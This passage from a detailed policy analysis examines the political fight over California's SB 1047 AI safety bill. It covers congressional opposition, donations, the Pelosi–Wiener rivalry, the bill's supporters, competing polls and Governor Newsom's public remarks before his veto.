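On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly, whose district overlaps with Lofgren's, and sent Newsom a copy. They gave Wiener credit for his amendments, particularly the new public reporting requirements, but still asked the legislature not to approve the bill. Before a key vote, Lofgren also personally urged other legislators to reject it, according to White and Korte's Politico article, which meetrajeshwar copied.

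Members of Congress don't vote on state bills and usually leave them to state legislators. The eight acknowledged in their letter that giving their views was "somewhat unusual", according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that GovTech republished. The American Prospect wrote that Pelosi appeared to be opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill for the first time in her decades in Congress.

London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, joined Pelosi in opposing the bill, so two prominent Democrats from Wiener's own city were against it. Breed wrote in an open letter that industry, government and community groups needed to work together more before the state legislated, and that a law should not add unnecessary bureaucracy, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

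### The arguments and the replies

Lofgren mainly argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers the bill described. She wrote that the bill would make companies follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet produced. Sunny Gandhi, vice president for political affairs at Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight signatories in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi said the claim about guidance was wrong because the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance, and NIST had published some in July.

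Gandhi was right about the first point, since the final text required developers to consider such guidance but not to follow it. He overstated the second point. When making the same case to Lofgren, Wiener had acknowledged that the July document was a draft and that NIST had not issued final guidance.

Lofgren's broader point was that developers had no standard way to establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the bill's text cannot settle that. Wiener replied that the companies had already committed to safety testing at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that a state that waited for perfectly clear standards would never legislate. Those commitments don't show that the tests were reliable. But tests too crude to support a law would also be too crude to support a company's assurance that its newest model was safe to release, and companies were releasing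 models all the time. Lofgren's argument is stronger against penalizing developers for misjudging a risk than against requiring them to look for one.

Each side was partly right about open-source models. Lofgren warned that entrepreneurs would not build on a model if its developer could switch it off at any time. The final text supports Wiener's reply that the shutdown duty ended once a model had left the developer's control. Lofgren's second warning, that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for other people's misuse, was harder to dismiss. Gandhi pointed out that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, but few people who modify a published model spend close to that much, and the original developer's duty of care extended to unmodified copies. Lofgren could also cite a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information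 Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that a California law could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous model in another state. That is only partly true, because the bill would have applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such controls might well be useful, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks on infrastructure, which the bill also covered.

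The members also complained that the bill ignored harms people were already suffering. Lofgren listed misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation. Wiener said that the state legislature, unlike Congress, generally handles such problems in separate bills, and he listed nine others then under consideration, including bills on election deepfakes and automated decisions. None of the nine dealt with the environment or job losses. Wiener's argument is still the better one, because a law against one danger is not defective for leaving out another. He also observed that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too.

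Lofgren asked for proof that advanced models had already caused catastrophic harm, while Wiener offered predictions that they would. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Both could have been right in August 2024, since they disagreed less about the facts than about whether a state should act on an informed warning or wait for demonstrated harm.

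Lofgren also feared that the bill would hurt California's economy. She thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state, and gave the example of Meta withholding some of its advanced models from Europe because of regulation there. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company that still did business in California. The comparison with Europe is also weak, because Meta has its headquarters in California and could not have escaped the bill just by withholding a model from customers there. Wiener recalled that people had made similar predictions about the state's data privacy law and had been wrong. Some researchers at leading AI companies, speaking anonymously to The American Prospect, also dismissed the idea of an exodus, and one called it "complete nonsense".

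The bill's text offers little direct support for Khanna's worry about small businesses, given its cost threshold. Lofgren and Eshoo raised nearly the opposite concern. They thought that if only a handful of firms had to comply, those firms would gain too much influence over the regulator, and they wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements.

Their last argument was that the federal government should regulate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California laws, including its privacy laws, against federal attempts to override them, but that AI was different because the national interest was greater and only Washington could negotiate with other countries about it. Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi noted that Congress could override SB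 1047 by passing its own law. Lofgren was also asking the state to wait for Congress when her party did not control the House. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation.

Some of the members later defended state AI laws. On 26 November 2025, Pelosi, Khanna and Bera signed a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), opposing a proposal to stop states from enforcing them. They wrote that the federal government had not enacted, or even seriously discussed, a comprehensive law on AI safety. They also praised SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier AI that Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047. Opposing SB 1047 and supporting SB 53 is consistent, because they impose different duties, but the praise is harder to reconcile with the claim that state legislatures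 should leave the subject to Congress. The change of president probably contributed to the shift, since these Democrats supported Joe Biden's federal AI policy, while Donald Trump wanted to block state laws. Lofgren, who had argued at greatest length for leaving the subject to Congress, did not sign the 2025 letter, though that doesn't necessarily mean she disagreed with it.

Gandhi said that the members were repeating industry talking points, and The American Prospect found much of the same language in letters from industry groups. But Lofgren and Eshoo said openly that their committee staff consulted academics and civil society as well as venture capitalists and companies. They also cited testimony by the linguist Emily Bender and a paper co-written by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, both critics of big AI companies. Many academics who studied discrimination and misinformation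 already thought that talk of AI catastrophe distracted from both problems, so Lofgren could have come to that view without the influence of lobbyists.

### Donations and investments

Most of the published evidence about the members' finances comes from one journalist, Garrison Lovely, whose articles favoured the bill. He examined the 20 largest career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna for The American Prospect. Leading AI companies and investors accounted for more than $2.7 million, and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill accounted for another $1.5 million. The combined $4.2 million was nearly half of what the three had received from those top contributors. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million.

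These figures are easy to misread. They include donations from companies' employees, and American companies cannot give directly to federal candidates from their own funds. Google employees live in Silicon Valley, so any politician from there will receive many donations from them. Much of the money came long before anyone had thought of SB 1047, because Lofgren and Eshoo had each been in Congress for about 30 years. The half is a share of the money from their top 20 contributors, not of all the money they raised. The figures cover only three of the eight signatories.

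Lofgren had a more specific connection, because her daughter worked on Google's legal team. After reporters discovered this in 2021, a watchdog group asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from her antitrust oversight roles, according to Lovely's opinion article in The Guardian. Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren, and she kept the roles. Her daughter's job was a fair reason to question her independence on matters affecting Google, which opposed SB 1047 as then written. It explains her letter less well, since Lovely also reported that Lofgren had obstructed earlier attempts to regulate technology. A politician with that record might oppose such a bill whoever employed her daughter, and companies tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

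The members also supported some measures that their donors had little reason to want. Khanna called for antitrust measures so that people would not depend on one or two platforms. Lofgren and Eshoo backed the bill's whistleblower protections and cited a news report about whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of illegally stopping staff from airing safety risks. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and the signatories to lead on similar protections in Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). It is easy to praise part of a bill while trying to defeat it, so the praise is only modest evidence of the members' independence from donors.

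The allegation against Pelosi concerned her family's shares. The American Prospect reported that, according to her financial disclosure for 2023, her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because members of Congress report their assets in broad bands. In June and July 2024 her husband, Paul Pelosi, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares for an estimated $2.4 million, and in July he sold 5,000 Microsoft shares for about $2.1 million.

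The household had a financial interest in these companies. If the veto had raised the value of all those holdings by 1 percent, it would have gained between $160,000 and $800,000. But the shares most exposed to AI hardly reacted to changes in the bill's prospects, so the real gain was probably far smaller or zero. The holdings might have made Pelosi more sympathetic to the industry in general, but they are a weak motive for opposing this particular bill, and nobody has produced evidence that she had them in mind.

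### The contest for Pelosi's seat

In August 2024 KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's House seat once she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. White and Korte wrote that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to undercut him before that contest, though they named no one who held this view. The theory would explain why she took such an unusual step. It also fits the attention her opposition received, since an official position against Wiener's best-known bill would make him look out of step with his city's most powerful Democrat.

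Pelosi denied the report, which Politico had published first, when it came up on KQED's radio programme Forum on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said. She said she did not want California to take a bad path on something so serious, and that her position had "nothing to do with elections". We would expect her to deny the report whether or not it was true, so her denial is weak evidence.

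Lofgren had written to Wiener nine days before Pelosi spoke, and none of the eight signatories represented San Francisco or had any obvious stake in who succeeded Pelosi. At most, the succession contest explains why Pelosi joined a campaign that other Democrats had started. Breed's letter weakens the theory further, because she was Wiener's ally and had no daughter in the race, yet took much the same position. A San Francisco Democrat could evidently oppose the bill simply because the city had so many AI companies.

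The expected contest between Wiener and Christine Pelosi never took place. Wiener had held back for years in deference to Nancy Pelosi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). He announced his candidacy on 22 October 2025, before she had said whether she would run again. CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025) quoted him as saying that he thought the world of her and did not know her plans. The Los Angeles Times reported that his timing appeared to have irked her. She announced her retirement in early November.

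In May 2026 Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors who had struggled to gain support. Pelosi said that Congress needed more women. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* reported that many observers saw the endorsement as a rebuke of Wiener. The endorsement helped Chan finish second to Wiener in the June primary, ahead of Saikat Chakrabarti, who had spent nearly $10 million of his own money.

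Wiener also won the general election in November. Chan conceded the day after the vote, when he led 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of ballots counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi congratulated him and offered her office's help with the transition. In his victory statement, he said that people, not massive corporations, should decide what works for the country, "including on AI". Some wealthy technology leaders had nonetheless backed his campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026).

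Pelosi's endorsement of Chan makes it somewhat more believable that she had been working against Wiener since 2024, but it doesn't show what she was thinking then. She clearly preferred another candidate by May 2026. However, Wiener had given her a new reason to be annoyed by entering the race before she left it, and the candidate she endorsed was not her daughter.

### Cover for a veto

The members of Congress failed to stop the bill in the legislature. The Assembly passed it nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Rivas, and the Senate soon followed. The extra no votes in the Senate came after three more months of industry lobbying, and nobody has identified a legislator who changed sides because of the letters.

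The members did more to help the bill's other opponents. OpenAI said in its letter against the bill that it shared Lofgren's concerns, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, cited both Lofgren and Khanna when it asked Newsom for a veto. A company that objects to regulation of its own products sounds less self-interested when Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has raised the same objection, even if she consulted the industry in forming her view.

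The political benefit was larger for Newsom. Without the opposition of Pelosi and eight other members of Congress, a veto would have looked like a Democratic governor siding with business against a Democratic legislature. Their opposition let him veto the bill as a Democrat taking one side of an argument within the party. He did not name them in his veto message, but their positions were public and well known among California politicians.

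The California Democrats who opposed the bill could also speak to Newsom as colleagues. White and Korte described Pelosi as close to him, and a Roll Call photograph shows him sitting with Lofgren at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after she had signed the letter asking for a veto. It is not known whether the two discussed the bill. Companies had ways of reaching him too. According to The American Prospect, Fast Company had reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby him for a veto. But a lobbyist is paid to argue for a client, and Newsom would have had more reason to trust Pelosi's advice about what Democrats would accept.

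Somebody in Newsom's office may have read the members' arguments closely. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in the veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), in a passage about work on AI risk that was already under way. A match that long seems unlikely to be chance, although both writers could have taken the phrase from a third document. Even if Newsom's staff did borrow the wording, they could have done so after he had decided to veto the bill.

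Pelosi's opposition more likely made a veto politically easier for Newsom than persuaded him to issue one. Lovely wrote in the Guardian that the "death knell" for the bill probably came from Pelosi. There is some reason to doubt this, because a month after her statement, Polymarket bettors who knew she opposed the bill still gave it close to even odds.

Less than an hour after the veto, Pelosi praised Newsom on X, writing that "AI springs from California". Lofgren commended him the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level". Newsom had not gone as far as saying this in his veto message.

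## Who pressed Newsom to sign the bill?

Unions, film stars, women's and parents' groups, leading AI researchers and more than 100 people who had worked at AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. Most polls suggested that Californians agreed with them. But these supporters could offer him little for signing beyond praise and a place in history, and few of them could hurt him politically over a veto.

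### The sponsors and the unions

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are organisations that help write and promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who helped draft the bill. Encode Justice organised young people. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, came up with CalCompute, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anonymous supporters of the bill told the blog that they lost because investors such as Ron Conway had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement was young and had never paid attention to things like recall elections.

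The sponsors described the rest of the coalition on the day of the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reporting over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures. They counted allies loosely, including the California legislature and "77% of California voters", but they also named the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the state's main labour federation.

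Unions had more leverage over Newsom than anyone else in the coalition because they had supplied over a third of the money for his campaign against the recall. However, the list of supporters does not show how hard each union pushed. A union with many bills before the governor has to choose which ones to use its influence on, and SB 1047 did nothing for wages or working conditions. Newsom had also shown after the recall that he was willing to disappoint unions.

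### Hollywood and the women's and parents' groups

Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature and wrote to Newsom in support of it only on 9 September. In the letter, the union's lobbyist mentioned fake pornographic images of its members, a problem SB 1047 did not address. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, gave Variety a more relevant reason when he said the bill covered only systems powerful enough to cause a mass disaster. The other Hollywood unions did not take part.

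On 17 September Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills the union had wanted, both restricting the use of digital replicas of performers. A week later more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others published a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 too. They reminded him that they had voted for him and thanked him for the replica bills, but said that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

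That was about as close as the campaign came to a threat. Several signatories had supported Newsom during the recall, including Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and Mark Ruffalo, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* quoted an anonymous person in touch with the signatories, who said some of them felt that "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills with such fanfare. There is no evidence that he planned this, and he had good reason to sign those bills whatever he thought of SB 1047. But by the time he decided on SB 1047, the union already had the laws it cared about most. The signatories, many of them outspoken Democrats, were also unlikely to support a Republican over AI safety.

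Among the actors who backed the bill, Joseph Gordon-Levitt had long followed effective altruism, a movement that treats AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns, while the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff". Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of the bill, thought the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that hurt AI, which fits Conover but not Gordon-Levitt.

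The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has around 500,000 members, also wrote to Newsom, as did Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, told him that "women have voted for [him] time and time again" partly because he resisted lobbyists on issues such as equal pay, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). ParentsTogether Action (2024), which claims to represent more than three million families, appealed to him "as a parent yourself" and praised him for moving first on gun safety and clean energy.

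Hendrycks likewise appealed to Newsom's legacy, saying that signing could be his "Pat Brown moment", after the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. This was probably a shrewd argument to make to a governor who liked California to lead the country. But Newsom could also be remembered for a different AI law, and he promised to work on one when he vetoed SB 1047. Nunes criticised him afterwards in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, writing that she did not expect such arguments from "progressive leaders like Gavin Newsom".

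### Researchers, employees and the Los Angeles Times

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the bill its scientific credibility. They are the two most cited AI researchers alive, and two of the three researchers often called the "godfathers" of modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that he opposed the bill, although The Verge listed him among its supporters.

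Bengio (2024) answered Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill in the same magazine. Like her, he would have preferred federal rules, but he thought the deadlock in Congress made state action indispensable. Hinton and Bengio's support made it hard to dismiss the bill as the work of people who did not understand AI. But it did not settle the scientific question for Newsom, because LeCun and Li opposed the bill and he knew Li personally.

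On 9 September more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a letter to Newsom. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. Some contradicted their own employers, which makes their warning more credible than one from an outside campaigner. But the signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, and some had already left. Newsom could have used the letter to defend signing the bill, but the signatories could not punish him for a veto.

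The Los Angeles Times editorial board supported the bill on 22 August, in *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). The board agreed that federal rules would ideally come first. But it argued that a California law would serve as a backstop until then, and could push the federal government to set standards that could replace the state's. This was a good reply to OpenAI and Zoe Lofgren, who wanted California to wait for Congress.

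### What Anthropic said

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, never asked Newsom to sign the bill. In July it sent a "Support if Amended" letter. It mainly objected that the planned Frontier Model Division could issue detailed guidance and that the state could enforce it before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted developers to face liability after a catastrophe instead. It also wanted narrower whistleblower protections and more time to report safety incidents, and it objected to making cloud providers check their customers' identities.

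After Wiener amended the bill in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the 21st that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei liked the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, and he thought the bill would give them a reason to make those protocols effective. He expected that companies like his could bear the cost of complying.

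Amodei still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. The legislature had not acted on his complaints about whistleblowers, reporting deadlines and cloud customers. He thought these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if Newsom's administration applied the law with restraint. He also criticised the bill's supporters for being slow to take unnecessary burdens seriously.

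Others summarised Anthropic's letter differently. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) called it "cautious support", while The American Prospect described it as just short of an endorsement. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill. All three descriptions are defensible, but Astral Codex Ten went too far in saying that the company "ultimately came out in support".

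The letter was still useful to the campaign because Anthropic, one of the few companies the law would have covered, had told the governor that it could comply. Amodei also dismissed other companies' threats to leave California as "just theater", The Verge reported. But the same letter could also have given Newsom a reason to hesitate, and Anthropic had not pressed him to sign.

### Elon Musk

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. He called the decision "a tough call" but wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Hendrycks, who advised Musk's AI company xAI on safety, said the two had spoken about the bill a few days before the endorsement.

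Astral Codex Ten was more excited about Musk's support than anyone else's, because nobody could call him a Democrat hostile to technology. His support might have impressed libertarian investors, but Newsom had little reason to care. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump in July, so he could hardly promise the governor political support, and Newsom had little to lose by disappointing him. Musk's alliance with Wiener was also odd, since Musk had called him a "pedophile-apologist" the month before.

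### The polls

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for tighter regulation of AI, conducted most of the California polls. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* describes the first, and *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the questions. AIPI conducted a second poll in August, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. In September, it wrote the questions with Ball for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

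The best-known national figure, 80% support for the bill, comes from a YouGov poll commissioned by one of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security Project Action. The group's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), gave neither the wording of the question nor the share of voters who opposed the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision reported it in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

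| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Commissioned by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | California voters | 77% support |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
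| Published late August | AIPI | Californians | 70% support |
| 11–13 September | YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The Latino Community Foundation, which backed the bill, also found 75 percent support among the state's Latino voters.

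Opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had paid for or conducted all of them, as Garrison Lovely acknowledged in The Guardian. The polls' wording gives this criticism some support. In July, AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave both sides' arguments, but the opponents' case included an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have put some respondents off.

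Bold Decision's question was much worse. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive companies away. The question included no argument for the bill. The reference to state bureaucrats was fair at the time, since Wiener had not yet removed the proposed regulator, but the bill's cost threshold excluded small start-ups. Wiener called it the most manipulative poll question he had ever seen.

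The September poll with Ball is the best of them. Its question described the bill's audits, its new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. It also gave both the objection that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents still supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. The lead narrowed to 54 to 28 when they considered more arguments from each side, and to 48 to 33 when they heard who was on each side, including Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against. So the bill was probably popular with Californians who had heard a fair description of it, but its lead was less secure than it appeared from the headline numbers.

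### Why broad support counted for less

Most respondents probably knew little or nothing about SB 1047 before a pollster described it. In Rosenblatt's poll, 87 percent said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but people can hear about AI without following a state bill on it. Opinion ranged from clear support to clear opposition depending on the description, which suggests that few people had firm views. Even after reading AIPI's July description, 34 percent did not know whether Newsom should sign.

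Californians also had little reason to base their votes on the issue. AIPI itself said that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". In its July poll, 38 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for their state representative if he or she supported the bill, 16 percent said they would be less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. These answers probably exaggerate the bill's importance, because voters also think about housing, crime and the price of petrol. In any case, Newsom could not run for governor again.

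The opponents were far fewer, but they knew the bill well and cared about it intensely. Suppose 62 of every 100 voters mildly prefer a signature and one investor strongly prefers a veto. The 62 will mostly forget about the bill by the next election, while the investor may remember it whenever Newsom asks for money or help. A governor would sign if he considered only the number of people on each side, but he might not if he also considered who would still be angry in a year.

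A disaster could have changed that calculation by giving voters a reason to remember the veto. AIPI did not ask in its July survey whether people would blame Newsom if he vetoed the bill and a catastrophe followed. Respondents could only have guessed how they would feel, because they had hardly considered such an event. The bill covered a class of models that barely existed in 2024, so a disaster might well have come after Newsom left office, and he could have argued that SB 1047 would not have prevented it.

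Some supporters tried to give politicians a reason to remember the veto even if no disaster followed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, urged readers to express their disappointment on social media and tag Newsom, so that policymakers would consider that disappointment when deciding on future bills.

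## What did Newsom say about the bill before he decided?

Newsom avoided taking a public position on SB 1047 while the legislature was considering it. His fullest remarks came on 17 September 2024, eight days after the bill reached him. He told a conference in San Francisco that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on AI development, and told the Los Angeles Times that he had not made up his mind.

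### The May summit and a quiet summer

Korte and Gardiner (2024) wrote in *5 questions for Gavin Newsom on AI* on the morning of 29 May that Newsom "doesn't comment on pending legislation (except when he does)". He had kept quiet about dozens of AI bills that spring, whereas Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, had quickly stopped his legislature's AI effort by threatening a veto.

That day California held a summit on generative AI in San Francisco with Stanford and Berkeley. Newsom had ordered it the previous September, and it drew guests from technology companies, labour, government and universities, according to *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). He said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". He warned that California could end up in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated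 or chased "the shiny object", as White (2024) reported in *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*. But he also said that when the inventors of a technology ask for regulation, "that's a different environment". He deflected a question about the safety-testing bill itself.

Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, whom he later named to his expert group, were on stage with him. Politico afterwards described Li as the interviewer, but Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* describes Newsom as the moderator. Li criticised a bill, evidently SB 1047, that would regulate models by their size. She worried that it would hurt smaller developers and protect big companies. She also said that human extinction was closer to science fiction than reality, and that disinformation, bias and privacy were "much more real problems".

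Newsom had therefore heard Li, a scientist he admired, object to regulating by size three months before the California Chamber of Commerce did so in its letter. Her objection differed somewhat from the one in his veto message, because she was worried about small developers and he wrote about dangerous small models.

Newsom revealed little about his position over the summer. After the August amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* that the bill's fate would come down to Newsom and that "for now, he's not telling". Mowshowitz thought that if Newsom had announced he would veto the bill, it would probably never have reached his desk. If so, Newsom passed up an easy way to stop it, which is modest evidence that he had not yet decided on a veto. But he may just have wanted to delay a fight involving Silicon Valley, Hollywood and the unions for as long as he could.

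### On stage at Dreamforce

*Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) announced a conversation about AI, climate change and the state's business climate on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where more than 40,000 people were expected. Benioff, who interviewed Newsom, was a close friend of his.

Newsom had already signed the two bills on digital replicas of performers that day. On stage he signed three more, on deceptive election content, and admitted that this was a bit of a "stunt", according to *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle report republished by Government Technology. According to *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (Lazzaro, 2024), one of the three required large platforms to remove or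 label such content around elections, another banned people from knowingly distributing it in the 120 days before a vote, and the third required political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. Newsom said that a fake video of Kamala Harris on Elon Musk's site X had prompted him to act.

Newsom called the bills he had signed "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that he then said he wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness", but found this hard with SB 1047 because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, adding, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?"

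He also wanted to protect California's lead in AI. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness. This was milder than the industry's warnings to him. TechCrunch reported that he thought people had probably overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt AI companies overnight, so he seems to have feared the combined effect of several laws more than this one.

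Newsom also told the audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said even its biggest promoters shared. He called this "a difficult place to land" and complained that the federal government had failed to regulate. He said of the possible harm to open-source developers, "I'm processing that."

The bill's opponents were already using much of his vocabulary. Google and Meta had warned of a chilling effect on code sharing, KQED reported. An *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill, which was still collecting signatures the day before Dreamforce, predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. The eight members of Congress had complained to him in August that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks", according to Roll Call. These phrases are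 common in policy arguments, so they don't prove that he took them from any particular letter. But he evidently knew the case against the bill well, and the reports of his talk contain no comparable praise for any of its provisions.

(One early report got this wrong. Lee, in *Gov. Newsom signs AI-related bills regulating Hollywood actor replicas and deep fakes*, wrote that he had not addressed SB 1047 in the conversation with Benioff. The version that the Los Angeles Times printed on 19 September said only that he had not yet decided on it.)

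### The interview with the Los Angeles Times

At the conference, Newsom also gave an interview to Wendy Lee of the Los Angeles Times. *Newsom signs bills to protect performers and fight deepfakes* (Lee, 2024) reported that he said that day he hadn't made up his mind. He called SB 1047 a rare bill where the decision depends on how persuasive the last person on the call was. "It's divided so many folks," he said.

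As an example, Newsom said that two AI leaders, whom he would not name, had argued about the bill in front of him that afternoon before he went on stage. In a fuller version that the Los Angeles Times published after the veto, he recalled thinking, "Here we go. Should I sign it, or should I not?" Their answers went back and forth between "absolutely" and "absolutely not". He said he took advantage of opportunities like this.

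The same article dates another well-known remark, that the bill had "created its own weather system", only to the days before the veto. The Chronicle's report places it on 17 September as well, apparently during the conversation with Benioff. Newsom added that he didn't know whether many people had read the bill, but that "a lot of people have feelings about it". He made both remarks, and called himself undecided, twelve days before he vetoed the bill.

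The comment about the last caller sounds like an admission that lobbying would decide the matter. If he meant it literally, access to him in late September mattered a great deal, and investors and members of Congress had more of it than the parents' groups did. But politicians often talk this way about close decisions, and he was describing how evenly the bill divided people he respected. The comment was also practical, because it gave both sides a reason to keep calling and no reason to attack him yet.

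Newsom also told Lee that SB 1047, whatever happened to it, was "not the last word" and "not the holy grail of regulation in this space". He wanted rules that the state could keep revising, without "overcompensating for anxieties that may never materialize".

### Would the bill have chilled open-source AI?

A law has a chilling effect if fear of its penalties stops people from doing things it allows. The people in question published AI models openly or built on published models, and SB 1047 would have treated these two groups very differently.

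Most of the open-source community had little to fear from the bill. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a published model would have had no duty to test it or write a safety protocol, because the bill's threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million. The same would have been true of a university laboratory or a hobbyist.

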